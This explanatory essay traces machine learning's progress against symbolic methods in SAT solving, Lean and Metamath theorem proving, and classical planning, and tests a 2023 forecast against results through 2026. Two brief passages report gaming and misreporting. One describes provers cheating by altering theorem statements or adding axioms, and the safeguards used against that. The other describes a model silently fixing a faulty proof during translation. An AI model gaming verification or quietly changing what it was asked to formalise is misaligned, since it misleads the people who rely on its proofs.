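Deployed systems have changed least. Green and colleagues tried their approach in five real systems, including tools that verify software and compare circuits. On new tasks, the machine-written solvers beat the existing ones in only two of the five. Some systems give their solver a series of related formulas and let it reuse earlier work, which the new solvers could not do. Others had never required proofs, so their existing solvers did not have to spend time producing them.

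The component measure is harder to apply to a solver written by a language model. Stockfish uses its learned network to evaluate every position during play, whereas the language model writes the solver in advance, so a company could use the solver every day without running any machine learning. The model replaced the programmer's work of inventing heuristics and tuning them by hand.

This is much closer to the plan that Tegmark and Omohundro set out in 2023 than to the history they cited for it. They wanted AI to write code that nobody has to trust, with the result checked by a program short enough for people to read. SAT solving was ready for this because it already had the checkers. Under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, every main-track entrant must supply proofs for unsatisfiable formulas, and a single wrong answer disqualifies an entrant.

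## Theorem proving in proof assistants

Tegmark and Omohundro's September 2023 forecast was about automated theorem proving, and its most direct test is in proof assistants. SAT solvers and provers such as Vampire search for proofs on their own, while a proof assistant checks each step of a proof that a person or another program writes. Until about 2020, people wrote nearly all of these proofs, with some help from symbolic tools. By October 2026, four AI systems had reportedly solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a test drawn from a notoriously hard university mathematics competition (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026, *SqueezeBench*).

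### Goals, tactics and the kernel

Here is a statement in Lean with a three-line proof.

```
example (m n k : ℕ) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih => exact Nat.succ_le_succ ih
```

The top line states that, for any natural numbers *n*, *m* and *k*, if *n* ≤ *m*, then *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*. The goal is what remains to be proved. A tactic is a command that closes a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The tactic "induction k" produces two goals. The first is *n* + 0 ≤ *m* + 0, which is the assumption *h*. The second is to prove *n* + (*k* + 1) ≤ *m* + (*k* + 1) from *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*, which Lean calls "ih". The last line does this with a library theorem that adding 1 to both sides preserves an inequality.

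A model that writes this proof has to predict the text after "by". It must choose induction, and apply it to *k*, because induction on *m* would leave harder goals. It must then name one theorem from a large library. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro put the number of theorems available in Lean at over 100,000. The possible moves can't be listed as they can in chess, because a tactic can contain any formula.

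Some tactics are small symbolic programs. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) uses a longer version of the example above and mentions "ring", which proves algebraic identities, and "linarith", which looks for contradictions among inequalities. The paper also notes that tactics sometimes produce incorrect proofs. This does no harm because every tactic must produce a detailed proof that the kernel checks against the rules of the logic, so nobody needs to trust the tactic or the person or model that chose it.

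### Lemma selection before neural provers

The strongest automation in proof assistants before language models came from symbolic provers. Lawrence Paulson and colleagues developed Sledgehammer for the proof assistant Isabelle in the 2000s. It picks a few hundred library facts that look relevant to the goal, translates them into a simpler logic, and runs outside provers such as E and Vampire on the result. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to rebuild it inside Isabelle, where the kernel can check it.

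The first step matters because outside provers perform poorly when they start with too many facts. Sledgehammer originally used a hand-written filter that favoured facts with the same symbols as the goal. In 2013 Daniel Kühlwein, Jasmin Blanchette, Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban added MaSh, a statistical method that learned from earlier proofs which facts tend to help prove which goals. Around the same time, Kaliszyk and Urban applied learned selection to the library built for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem about stacking spheres. With this selection, automatic provers proved 39% of the library's roughly 14,000 theorems without human help.

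So machine learning reached proof assistants at about the date Tegmark and Omohundro give for other fields. But it only chose the lemmas, and symbolic programs still found the proofs.

### GPT-f

GPT-f used a language model to propose every proof step. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) argue that automated provers are limited by their difficulty in inventing new mathematical expressions, which a language model might be able to supply.

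Their example is the proof that 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, where each step cites an earlier theorem and gives the substitutions for its variables. One useful theorem is that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. To apply it, the prover has to choose the third thing, which the goal doesn't indicate. The human proof uses 4 + 1, which leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5.

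Polu and Sutskever extracted about three million proof steps from the 38,000 theorems in Metamath's main library, and held out about 1,000 theorems for the final test. Their largest model had 774 million parameters. They first trained it on either general text or mathematical papers and code, and found that the papers and code helped more. They then trained it to produce the next proof step from the current goal.

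In a search, the model generated 32 possible steps for a goal, and a Metamath kernel rejected the invalid ones. The search then moved to the open goal whose chain of steps the model assigned the highest probability. For example, a goal reached by two steps with probabilities of 50% and 40% has a chain probability of 20%, so a goal reached by a single step with a probability of 30% would come first.

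GPT-f proved 56.22% of the test theorems, compared with 21.16% for the previous best system. That system also used neural networks, so they were already in the lead before GPT-f. GPT-f also found some shorter proofs that Metamath's maintainers accepted into the library. Polu and Sutskever believed this was the first time a community of formal mathematicians had adopted proofs from a deep learning system.

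### What the 82.6% was measured on

HyperTree Proof Search, from Meta, adapted AlphaZero's search to proofs. A chess player needs only one good move, but a tactic helps only if the prover can prove every goal it creates. Lample and colleagues therefore had a network estimate the chance of proving each goal, and scored a tactic by multiplying the chances of all the goals it created. A tactic that leaves two goals with chances of 90% and 50% scores 45%, which is worse than a tactic that leaves a single goal with a chance of 60%.

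The most impressive number in Tegmark and Omohundro's case for their forecast comes from this system. They wrote that deep learning provers could already prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems "with no human input whatsoever". The number is real, but the description is misleading in two ways.

After learning from human proofs of other theorems, the system proved 65.4% of the theorems in a held-out part of the library. Lample and colleagues then let it practise on those same theorems, without showing it the library's proofs, and learn from its own attempts. This raised the score to 82.6%. The kernel checked every proof, so they were all valid, but 65.4% is a better guide to how the system would do on a theorem it had never tried.

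Second, the system had plenty of human input. It learned from proofs people had written, and people had arranged the library so that the lemmas needed for a theorem usually come before it.

Results in Lean were more modest. The usual test was miniF2F, which *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes as 488 high-school-level problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad, with half reserved for the final test. Manrique and colleagues report that the best prover solved 29.2% of the test problems when miniF2F appeared in 2021. Lample and colleagues raised the best score on a related set of problems from 31% to 42%, so a leading Lean prover still failed on more than half of them a year before the forecast.

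### AlphaProof

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of them in Lean, including the hardest of the six.

DeepMind published the details of AlphaProof in *Nature* in 2025. The system combines a language model with an AlphaZero-style search, and its main innovation was a way around the shortage of training data. DeepMind had another language model translate about a million problems, without solutions, from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, producing several versions of each. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from every proof that Lean accepted. A mistranslated problem could still serve as an exercise, because Lean could check any proof or disproof of it.

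For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants of each problem and trained on them before trying the original again. Lample and colleagues did something similar with the held-out Metamath statements, but the whole purpose of AlphaProof's extra training was to practise on the target problem.

For the silver-medal result, people translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

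A year later, proof assistants turned out to be unnecessary for this kind of problem. An OpenAI model was among those that solved five of the six problems in 2025. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, under the contestants' time limits and without tools, and former medallists graded them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports. OpenAI ran this test itself, but the olympiad's coordinators certified a gold-medal score for another system that year, according to Manrique and colleagues.

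The result surprised well-informed people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* notes that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal in 2025 below 20%. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time.

### AlphaGeometry and Wu's method

AlphaGeometry, the first version of the system that solved the 2024 geometry problem, relied mostly on symbolic programs, although people often cite it as a success for neural networks. It uses its own language for geometry rather than Lean. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from the given figure. If that does not solve the problem, a language model suggests adding something to the figure, and the engine tries again.

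For example, suppose the task is to prove that if the sides *AB* and *AC* of a triangle are equal, then the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. The model might add the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The sides of triangle *ABD* then equal those of triangle *ACD*, so the two triangles are congruent, and the engine can finish the proof.

Trieu Trinh and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2024 that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. They gave the previous best result as 10, from a method the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun introduced in the 1970s. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 alone, and 18 with hand-written rules for adding points.

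Wu's method turns a figure into algebra. Each point gets coordinates, and each assumption becomes one or more equations. For example, "*D* is the midpoint of *BC*" becomes two. The program then uses these equations to simplify the equation to be proved. If it reduces to 0 = 0, the theorem holds, apart from degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues retested the method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists and AlphaGeometry to Outperform Gold Medalists at IMO Geometry* and found that it solved 15 of the 30 problems rather than 10.

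| Method | Solved, out of 30 | Learned part |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine | 14 | None |
| Wu's method | 15 | None |
| Wu's method and the engine | 21 | None |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | Suggests additions to the figure |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 | Suggests additions to the figure |

The purely symbolic combination needed only a laptop and at most five minutes per problem. The language model still raised the best total from 21 to 27. The original comparison, 25 against 10, had made the gap between learned and symbolic methods look more than twice as large. The sample is also small, at thirty problems, so each one is worth over three percentage points.

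### The provers of 2025 and 2026

The provers that followed AlphaProof mostly write a whole proof, or a large piece of one, and then check it with Lean. Their training usually includes reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not.

A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so developers needed ways to make hard problems easier. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) uses a large general model to split a theorem into smaller statements and a smaller prover to prove them. Its training examples combine the general model's reasoning with the finished proof. Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) trains on made-up problems of increasing difficulty and learns to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages. ByteDance's Seed-Prover (2025) proves useful lemmas first and keeps them for later attempts.

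Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to split proofs into subgoals, and this part of their reasoning holds up well. They were building on existing work. *FIMO* (2023) describes Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a 2022 method that turns an informal proof into a formal outline with gaps and leaves the gaps to automated provers.

Scores then rose quickly, as PutnamBench shows. Its developers reported that no method they tested at its launch in 2024 solved more than 1% of the problems. Most of the later scores here come from the January 2026 leaderboard, as reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

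| Prover | Solved, out of 672 | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 2025 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 2025 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover, 2025 | 329 | "Medium" setting |
| Hilbert, 2025 | 462 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, 2025 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip |
| Aleph, January 2026 | 668 | $68 on average |
| Aleph, August 2026 | 672 | $74 on average |

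The provers had very different budgets, so the table partly measures spending. In January, Logical Intelligence's prover, Aleph, solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. The figures for the complete solution come from the company's own page, *Aleph prover* (2026), but Lean can check the proofs regardless of who produced them. The average proof had 924 lines and 18 lemmas, and Aleph called Lean 2,538 times to find it.

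Smaller open models have not kept up. In April 2026 *Compile to Compress* reported a record score of 110 for provers with about 32 billion parameters. But general-purpose models have done well without being built for Lean. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* found that ordinary coding agents had solved 220 PutnamBench problems by around December 2025, which would have put them third on the leaderboard at the time.

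Old competition problems and their solutions may appear in the models' training data. The Putnam Competition of December 2025 avoided this because its problems were new. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover had solved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition, and the other 4 in the following days. Later provers also solved all 12, but by then solutions were public.

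Both standard tests are now saturated. The best miniF2F score reached 99.6% in 2025, leaving one of the 244 test problems unsolved. Provers can still improve on harder tests. In May 2026, *MerLean-Prover* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, proved only 10 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench.

SqueezeBench is harder to exhaust because its problems have no final answer. Systems try to improve bounds on quantities that mathematicians know only in small cases, such as the length of the shortest ruler with *n* marks on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. They must prove in Lean that each new bound is correct and better than the current record. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had up to an hour for each of the 20 records and improved all of them. Newer models later improved 19 of the 20 again. But the initial records were deliberately weak, and none of the first agents'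 bounds beat the best published ones. Finding and proving a known result is useful, but it is easier than finding a new one.

### New mathematics in 2026

During 2026, AI companies moved from contest problems to open research questions. In February, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge, and its model wrote the proofs in ordinary language. After hearing from experts, the company said at least five were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. One proof the company had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

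In August OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, with a Lean proof for each. Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no "sorry", the word that tells Lean to accept a step without proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) puts the stated computing cost at about $2,000 for all ten. A Lean proof does not show who deserves credit for the ideas, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

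The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. These figures don't give the model's success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and has not released the failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked it to publish them.

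OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

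Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. The only check on those is review by human experts, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean.

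Outsiders cannot check some claims. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it.

### What a Lean proof does not check

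A Lean proof makes it nearly certain that the formal statement is true, but it does not show that the statement means what people think it means, or that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Both problems come from autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of the second problem. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model used the correct one without noting the change, so the Lean proof compiled even though the original argument was wrong.

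Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's most famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, announced in September. At one point the paper controls a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean code does not show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen himself thinks the code does contain a solution, according to the Hindustan Times.

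They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. So no translator can be perfect for every possible text. This matters much less in practice, because to trust a theorem, people only have to read its formal statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

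Even that reading can go wrong. People translated the PutnamBench problems into Lean by hand, and researchers had used them for two years. Aleph still found 28 problems, about one in 24, whose formal version did not match the English, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. The kernel would have accepted any valid proofs of the faulty versions.

Provers can also cheat by changing the statement or adding an axiom. SqueezeBench guards against this with Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, which checks that the submitted file proves exactly the original statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels then check the proof, so an error in one would probably not let an invalid proof through.

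### How the forecast turned out

Tegmark and Omohundro were right that theorem proving was about to change. When they wrote, the best Lean provers did poorly on school competition problems. AlphaProof earned its silver medal ten months later, provers had solved nearly all of miniF2F by the end of 2025, and scores on PutnamBench rose from under 1% to 100% in about two years. If AlphaProof's medal counts as the first clear win, the change easily meets the three-year standard for abruptness, at least in test results.

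In proof assistants, people had written most of the proofs, so the change was different from the one suggested by their comparison to fields "dominated by GOFAI". Learned provers mainly took over work people had been doing, and the symbolic programs stayed in use. Vampire, a symbolic prover, still wins the competition for provers of its kind, and a learned prover writing in Lean uses the same symbolic tactics as a person would. The kernel also does far more work than before, since Aleph needed about 1.7 million calls to Lean to complete PutnamBench.

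Mathematics that models write in ordinary language is the clearest case of learning without any symbolic part. It was good enough for a gold medal in 2025, and most of OpenAI's main results from October were still in that form seven weeks later. Mathematicians are now asking for more of this work to be written in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

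## Automated planning

Like theorem proving, planning looks for a sequence of legal steps from a known start to a goal. In classical planning the steps are actions, such as moving a lift or loading a truck, and people specify in advance exactly what each action does. Symbolic programs led the field in 2014, and no learned method rivalled the best of them until 2025 or 2026.

### A problem with three blocks

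In Blocksworld, the field's standard toy problem, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The planner stores a state as a list of the facts that are true in it. Here the facts are that C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, C is clear, B is clear, and the hand is empty. "Clear" means that nothing is on top. The goal is a shorter list: A is on B, and B is on C.

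Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the hand can do it, and effects, which add facts to the list and delete others.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | Holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty |
| Put down X | Holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | Holding X |
| Stack X on Y | Holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | Holding X, Y clear |
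| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | Holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting list to one that contains every goal fact. The shortest plan here has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. The order matters because if the hand puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B.

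Three blocks and a hand have only 22 possible states, so a program could try them all. Ten blocks have almost 59 million possible arrangements on the table, and researchers now test planners on problems with hundreds of blocks.

### How a planner searches

Fast Downward competed in 2004, and many later planners, including LAMA, build on it. Fast Downward and LAMA both search forwards from the start. Each planner keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet explored. It uses a heuristic to estimate how many actions remain from each state to the goal. It takes the state with the lowest estimate, applies every legal action, and adds the resulting states to the queue.

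One successful way to get this estimate is to ignore everything that actions delete. In this simplified problem, after the hand unstacks C from A, it holds C but still counts as empty, so it can pick up A at once. Five actions reach the goal: unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The estimate for the starting state is 5, but the true distance is 6 because a real hand has to put C down.

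The estimate can also send the search the wrong way. Only two actions are legal at the start.

| First action | Estimated actions left | True number left |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | 5 | 5 |
| Pick up B | 4 | 7 |

A planner that always follows the lowest estimate picks up B and stacks it on C, which buries A under two blocks. The estimate there is still 4, although the true distance is 8. The only legal action from that position leads back to a state the planner has already reached, so it returns to its queue and takes C off A instead. In a large problem, such a mistake can make the planner examine millions of extra states.

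Even the simplified problem can be hard to solve in the fewest actions, so the FF heuristic, which LAMA uses, looks for a reasonably short solution instead. *Learning and Tuning Meta-heuristics in Plan Space Planning* (2016) explains that LAMA uses several queues to combine FF with a second estimate, which counts landmarks. Landmarks are facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as "A is clear" in the example. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) adds that LAMA favours "helpful" actions, roughly those that begin the simplified solution. People designed all these techniques by hand. The techniques work in any domain, which is a family of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions.

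LAMA accepts any valid plan and then looks for shorter ones, whereas an optimal planner must guarantee the shortest. Such a planner usually uses A* search, which ranks each state by the number of actions taken so far plus a heuristic estimate of the number remaining. The guarantee holds if the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never overestimates. The length of the shortest plan for the simplified problem, where actions delete nothing, is an admissible estimate because every plan for the real problem also solves the simplified one.

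In the example, when A* takes the finished tower, reached in six actions, from its queue, every other state in the queue has a total of at least six, which proves that no shorter plan exists. Search can also prove that a problem has no solution. If the goal were "A on B and B on A", a planner could explore all 22 states, empty its queue and report that no plan exists.

### Learning in the planning competition

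Researchers have compared planners at the International Planning Competition since 1998, and the competition included learning well before 2014. *The First Learning Track of the International Planning Competition* describes the 2008 track, in which programs used practice problems from a domain to get better at planning in that domain. The competition held further learning tracks in 2011, 2014 and 2023.

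In the main tracks of the International Planning Competition, the planner LAMA won the 2008 contest for planners that accept any valid plan, scoring 235.58 points to the baseline's 175.73, according to the competition's results poster. An updated version won in 2011. By about 2014 the leading entries included portfolios, which run several planners on each problem, according to a timeline of winning techniques in *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2019).

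Learning suited portfolios of planners because a program could learn which planner to run. One such family, IBaCoP, first competed in 2014. For the 2018 contest, its developers trained one version, IBaCoP2, on past competitions to choose planners for each problem (*IBaCoP-2018 and IBaCoP2-2018*, 2018). It scored 66, compared with 107 for the 2011 version of LAMA. Most of the gap came from domains in which an action's effects depend on the current state, such as flipping a switch that turns a lamp on or off. IBaCoP2 led 46 to 43 on the other domains. But a sister version that gave each of its planners equal time did better than IBaCoP2 overall.

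Delfi, which won the 2018 optimal track, was the first clear success for a neural network. Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues explain in *Delfi* that the program turns a planning problem into a graph and draws the graph as a 128-by-128-pixel greyscale picture. A small convolutional network then estimates the probability that each of 17 symbolic planners will solve the problem within 30 minutes. Delfi runs the planner with the highest probability for the full 30 minutes.

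Delfi solved 126 of 200 problems, and the next two entrants solved 124 each. The best of its 17 planners, SymBA*, would have solved 121 alone, while choosing the best planner for each problem would have solved 144. The network therefore gained 5 of a possible 23 extra problems. Even that gain disappeared in Delfi 2, which differed only in how it drew the pictures. It solved 105, fewer than SymBA* alone, and Katz and colleagues could not fully explain why.

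In 2023 the learning track tested networks that guide the planning itself. It had ten domains, each with about 99 easy practice problems and 90 test problems, and many of the test problems were far larger (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023, *IPC 2023*). A plan's score was the length of the best known plan divided by its own length, so a plan twice as long as the best known one earned half a point.

The winner, GOFAI, learned which actions a symbolic planner could leave out of its search. It scored 508.5, while LAMA, an untrained planner that the organisers ran for comparison, scored 517.6. The runner-up, HUZAR, used a graph neural network and scored 467.0. Two other neural entries, Muninn and ASNets, scored 226.3 and 29.1. Muninn's score understates what it could do, because its developers had optimised it for graphics processors, which the contest did not allow.

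Later experiments on the same 900 problems narrowed the gap. *Return to Tradition* (2024) counts the problems each planner solved, regardless of plan length.

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, stopping at its first plan | 280 | 190 | 87 | 557 |
| Best learned heuristic | 265 | 161 | 76 | 502 |
| FF heuristic alone | 275 | 112 | 43 | 430 |
| Muninn | 223 | 96 | 46 | 365 |

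The best learned heuristic was a statistical method that describes a state as a graph, counts patterns in the graph, and fits a formula that predicts the distance to the goal. It beat the FF heuristic and the neural networks in the test, but not LAMA, which combines several estimates and search techniques.

Learned methods can still beat LAMA in individual domains. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) reports a learned policy that solved every test problem in Blocksworld, Spanner and Miconic (in which a lift carries passengers between floors), and 73% of those in Transport, a delivery domain.

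### Can language models plan?

PlanBench, a set of tests from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, became the main evidence that language models could not plan. In 2023 the group reported that GPT-4, the best model it tried, produced a correct plan about 12% of the time on average across the test domains. Kambhampati argued that the models retrieved something similar to text they had seen, and that they could help with planning only if a symbolic program checked their suggestions.

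To test this explanation, the group disguised the names of the objects and actions. "Unstack C from A" might become "feast C from A", with every rule unchanged. A symbolic planner does equally well on both versions because it uses names only as labels. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary language model scored 62.5% on plain Blocksworld, but that such models did very poorly on the disguised version.

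OpenAI's reasoning model o1 weakened the argument. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that an early version solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, of which earlier models had solved only a few percent. These problems had only three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. The paper also reports tests on longer problems and on problems with no solution, which showed that the gains were "not general or robust".

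A year later, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems. The researchers generated 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 learning track, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. Each planner had 30 minutes on one processor core. A later revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

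| Program | Solved with ordinary names, out of 360 | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won main tracks of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and Seipp helped build Scorpion Maidu, so they had little reason to favour the language models.

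These results refute the general claim that language models cannot plan, but they are weaker evidence that the models plan better than symbolic programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by only 11 problems, with one attempt at each, and fell 3 behind when the names were disguised. The competition's organisers had also designed these domains to reward domain-specific knowledge, which the general-purpose planners lacked.

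In the Spanner domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners, and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner breaks after one use. An estimate that ignores deletions treats one spanner as enough for every nut, so it does not penalize walking past a spanner the worker will need. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 Spanner problems. GPT-5 and both Gemini models solved all 45, which can be done with the simple rule of picking up as many spanners as there are nuts. In Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up their tasks, LAMA solved 34 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

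Memory of familiar domains may explain some of the models' success. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from its structure even when the names were random. But in the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were disguised.

The models also need far more computing resources. Symbolic planners typically solve these problems in seconds on one core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. And when a model fails to find a plan, the user can conclude very little, because one might still exist. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether the models could find some valid plan. They say that symbolic planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest.

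### Heuristics written by language models

An approach that takes less computation is to have a language model write the heuristic once for each domain and use an ordinary search to find the plans, much as language models have rewritten SAT solvers. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gave a model a description of a domain, two practice problems and some sample code, and had it write a heuristic in Python. The researchers requested 25 heuristics per domain and kept the one that solved the most practice problems.

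The heuristic that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block that is out of place and 2 for each block on top of it. In the three-block example, A is out of place with C on top, which adds 3. B is out of place with nothing on it, which adds 1. The estimate is therefore 4. It is cruder than FF's estimate of 5 but much quicker to calculate.

A simple Python planner solved 373 of 720 problems with heuristics from DeepSeek-R1 and 243 with the FF heuristic. Fast Downward, which runs much faster because it is written in C++, solved 324 with its best hand-written heuristic, and the statistical method from *Return to Tradition* solved 371. Model fees for all the experiments totaled about $7. As in SAT solving, a bad heuristic only slows the search. However, Corrêa and colleagues compared heuristics within a basic search and did not include the full LAMA planner.

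*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applied a similar idea to problems with quantities, such as fuel, and matched leading planners in many cases. These heuristics help find a plan, but they can overestimate the distance to the goal, so A* cannot use them to prove that a plan is the shortest.

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, removed that limitation in October 2026. They had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic in Lean, together with a proof that it never overestimates. The proof has two parts. The estimate must be 0 at every goal, and for any action *a* that leads from a state *s* to a state *s'*, it must satisfy

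*h*(*s*) ≤ cost(*a*) + *h*(*s'*).

So one action can lower the estimate by at most the action's cost. Since the estimate must reach 0 by the end of any plan, it cannot start above the plan's total cost.

For Miconic, the agent's heuristic is 2*W* + *R* + *F*, where *W* is the number of waiting passengers, *R* the number in the lift, and *F* the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. If the lift is on floor 1 with a passenger going to floor 5, and another passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5, the estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The shortest plan also has five actions: go to floor 3, let the passenger in, go to floor 5, let one passenger out, and let the other out.

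Lean's kernel checks the proof once, and the proof then covers every problem of any size in the domain that passes some simple tests. Those tests revealed an error in the 2023 competition's practice problems, where a robot stood on a tile marked as clear.

LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 competition problems within five minutes each, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that needs no preparation for each domain, solved 221. Much of that lead comes from one domain, Spanner, but LeanPlan still leads by 209 to 191 without it. Scorpion solved more problems in four of the ten competition domains. In three new domains, which the language model that wrote the heuristics could not have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 problems and Scorpion solved 51. Writing a heuristic and its proof took about 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain on average, and the finished planner runs without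 the language model.

LeanPlan's proofs cover optimal plans but not unsolvable problems. Some symbolic planners can produce certificates for both, which a separate program can check.

### Planning around 2014 and since

The competition record shows no revolution in 2014. SymBA*, that year's winner among optimal planners, was symbolic. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) revived planners from past contests, ran them on modern computers alongside recent ones, and found that progress over 28 years "has been steady". Machine learning did not take over after Delfi's win in 2018 either. All the winners of the 2023 main tracks built on Fast Downward, and the top eight planners in the 2018 contest for finding any valid plan had used FF or a variant of it.

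A learned method may have only just clearly beaten the best symbolic planners for the first time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's margin was too small and too dependent on names to count. LeanPlan's lead is larger, but it comes from its developers' own tests, which compare a planner prepared for each domain with a general one. If it counts, the three years allowed for an abrupt change run until October 2029.

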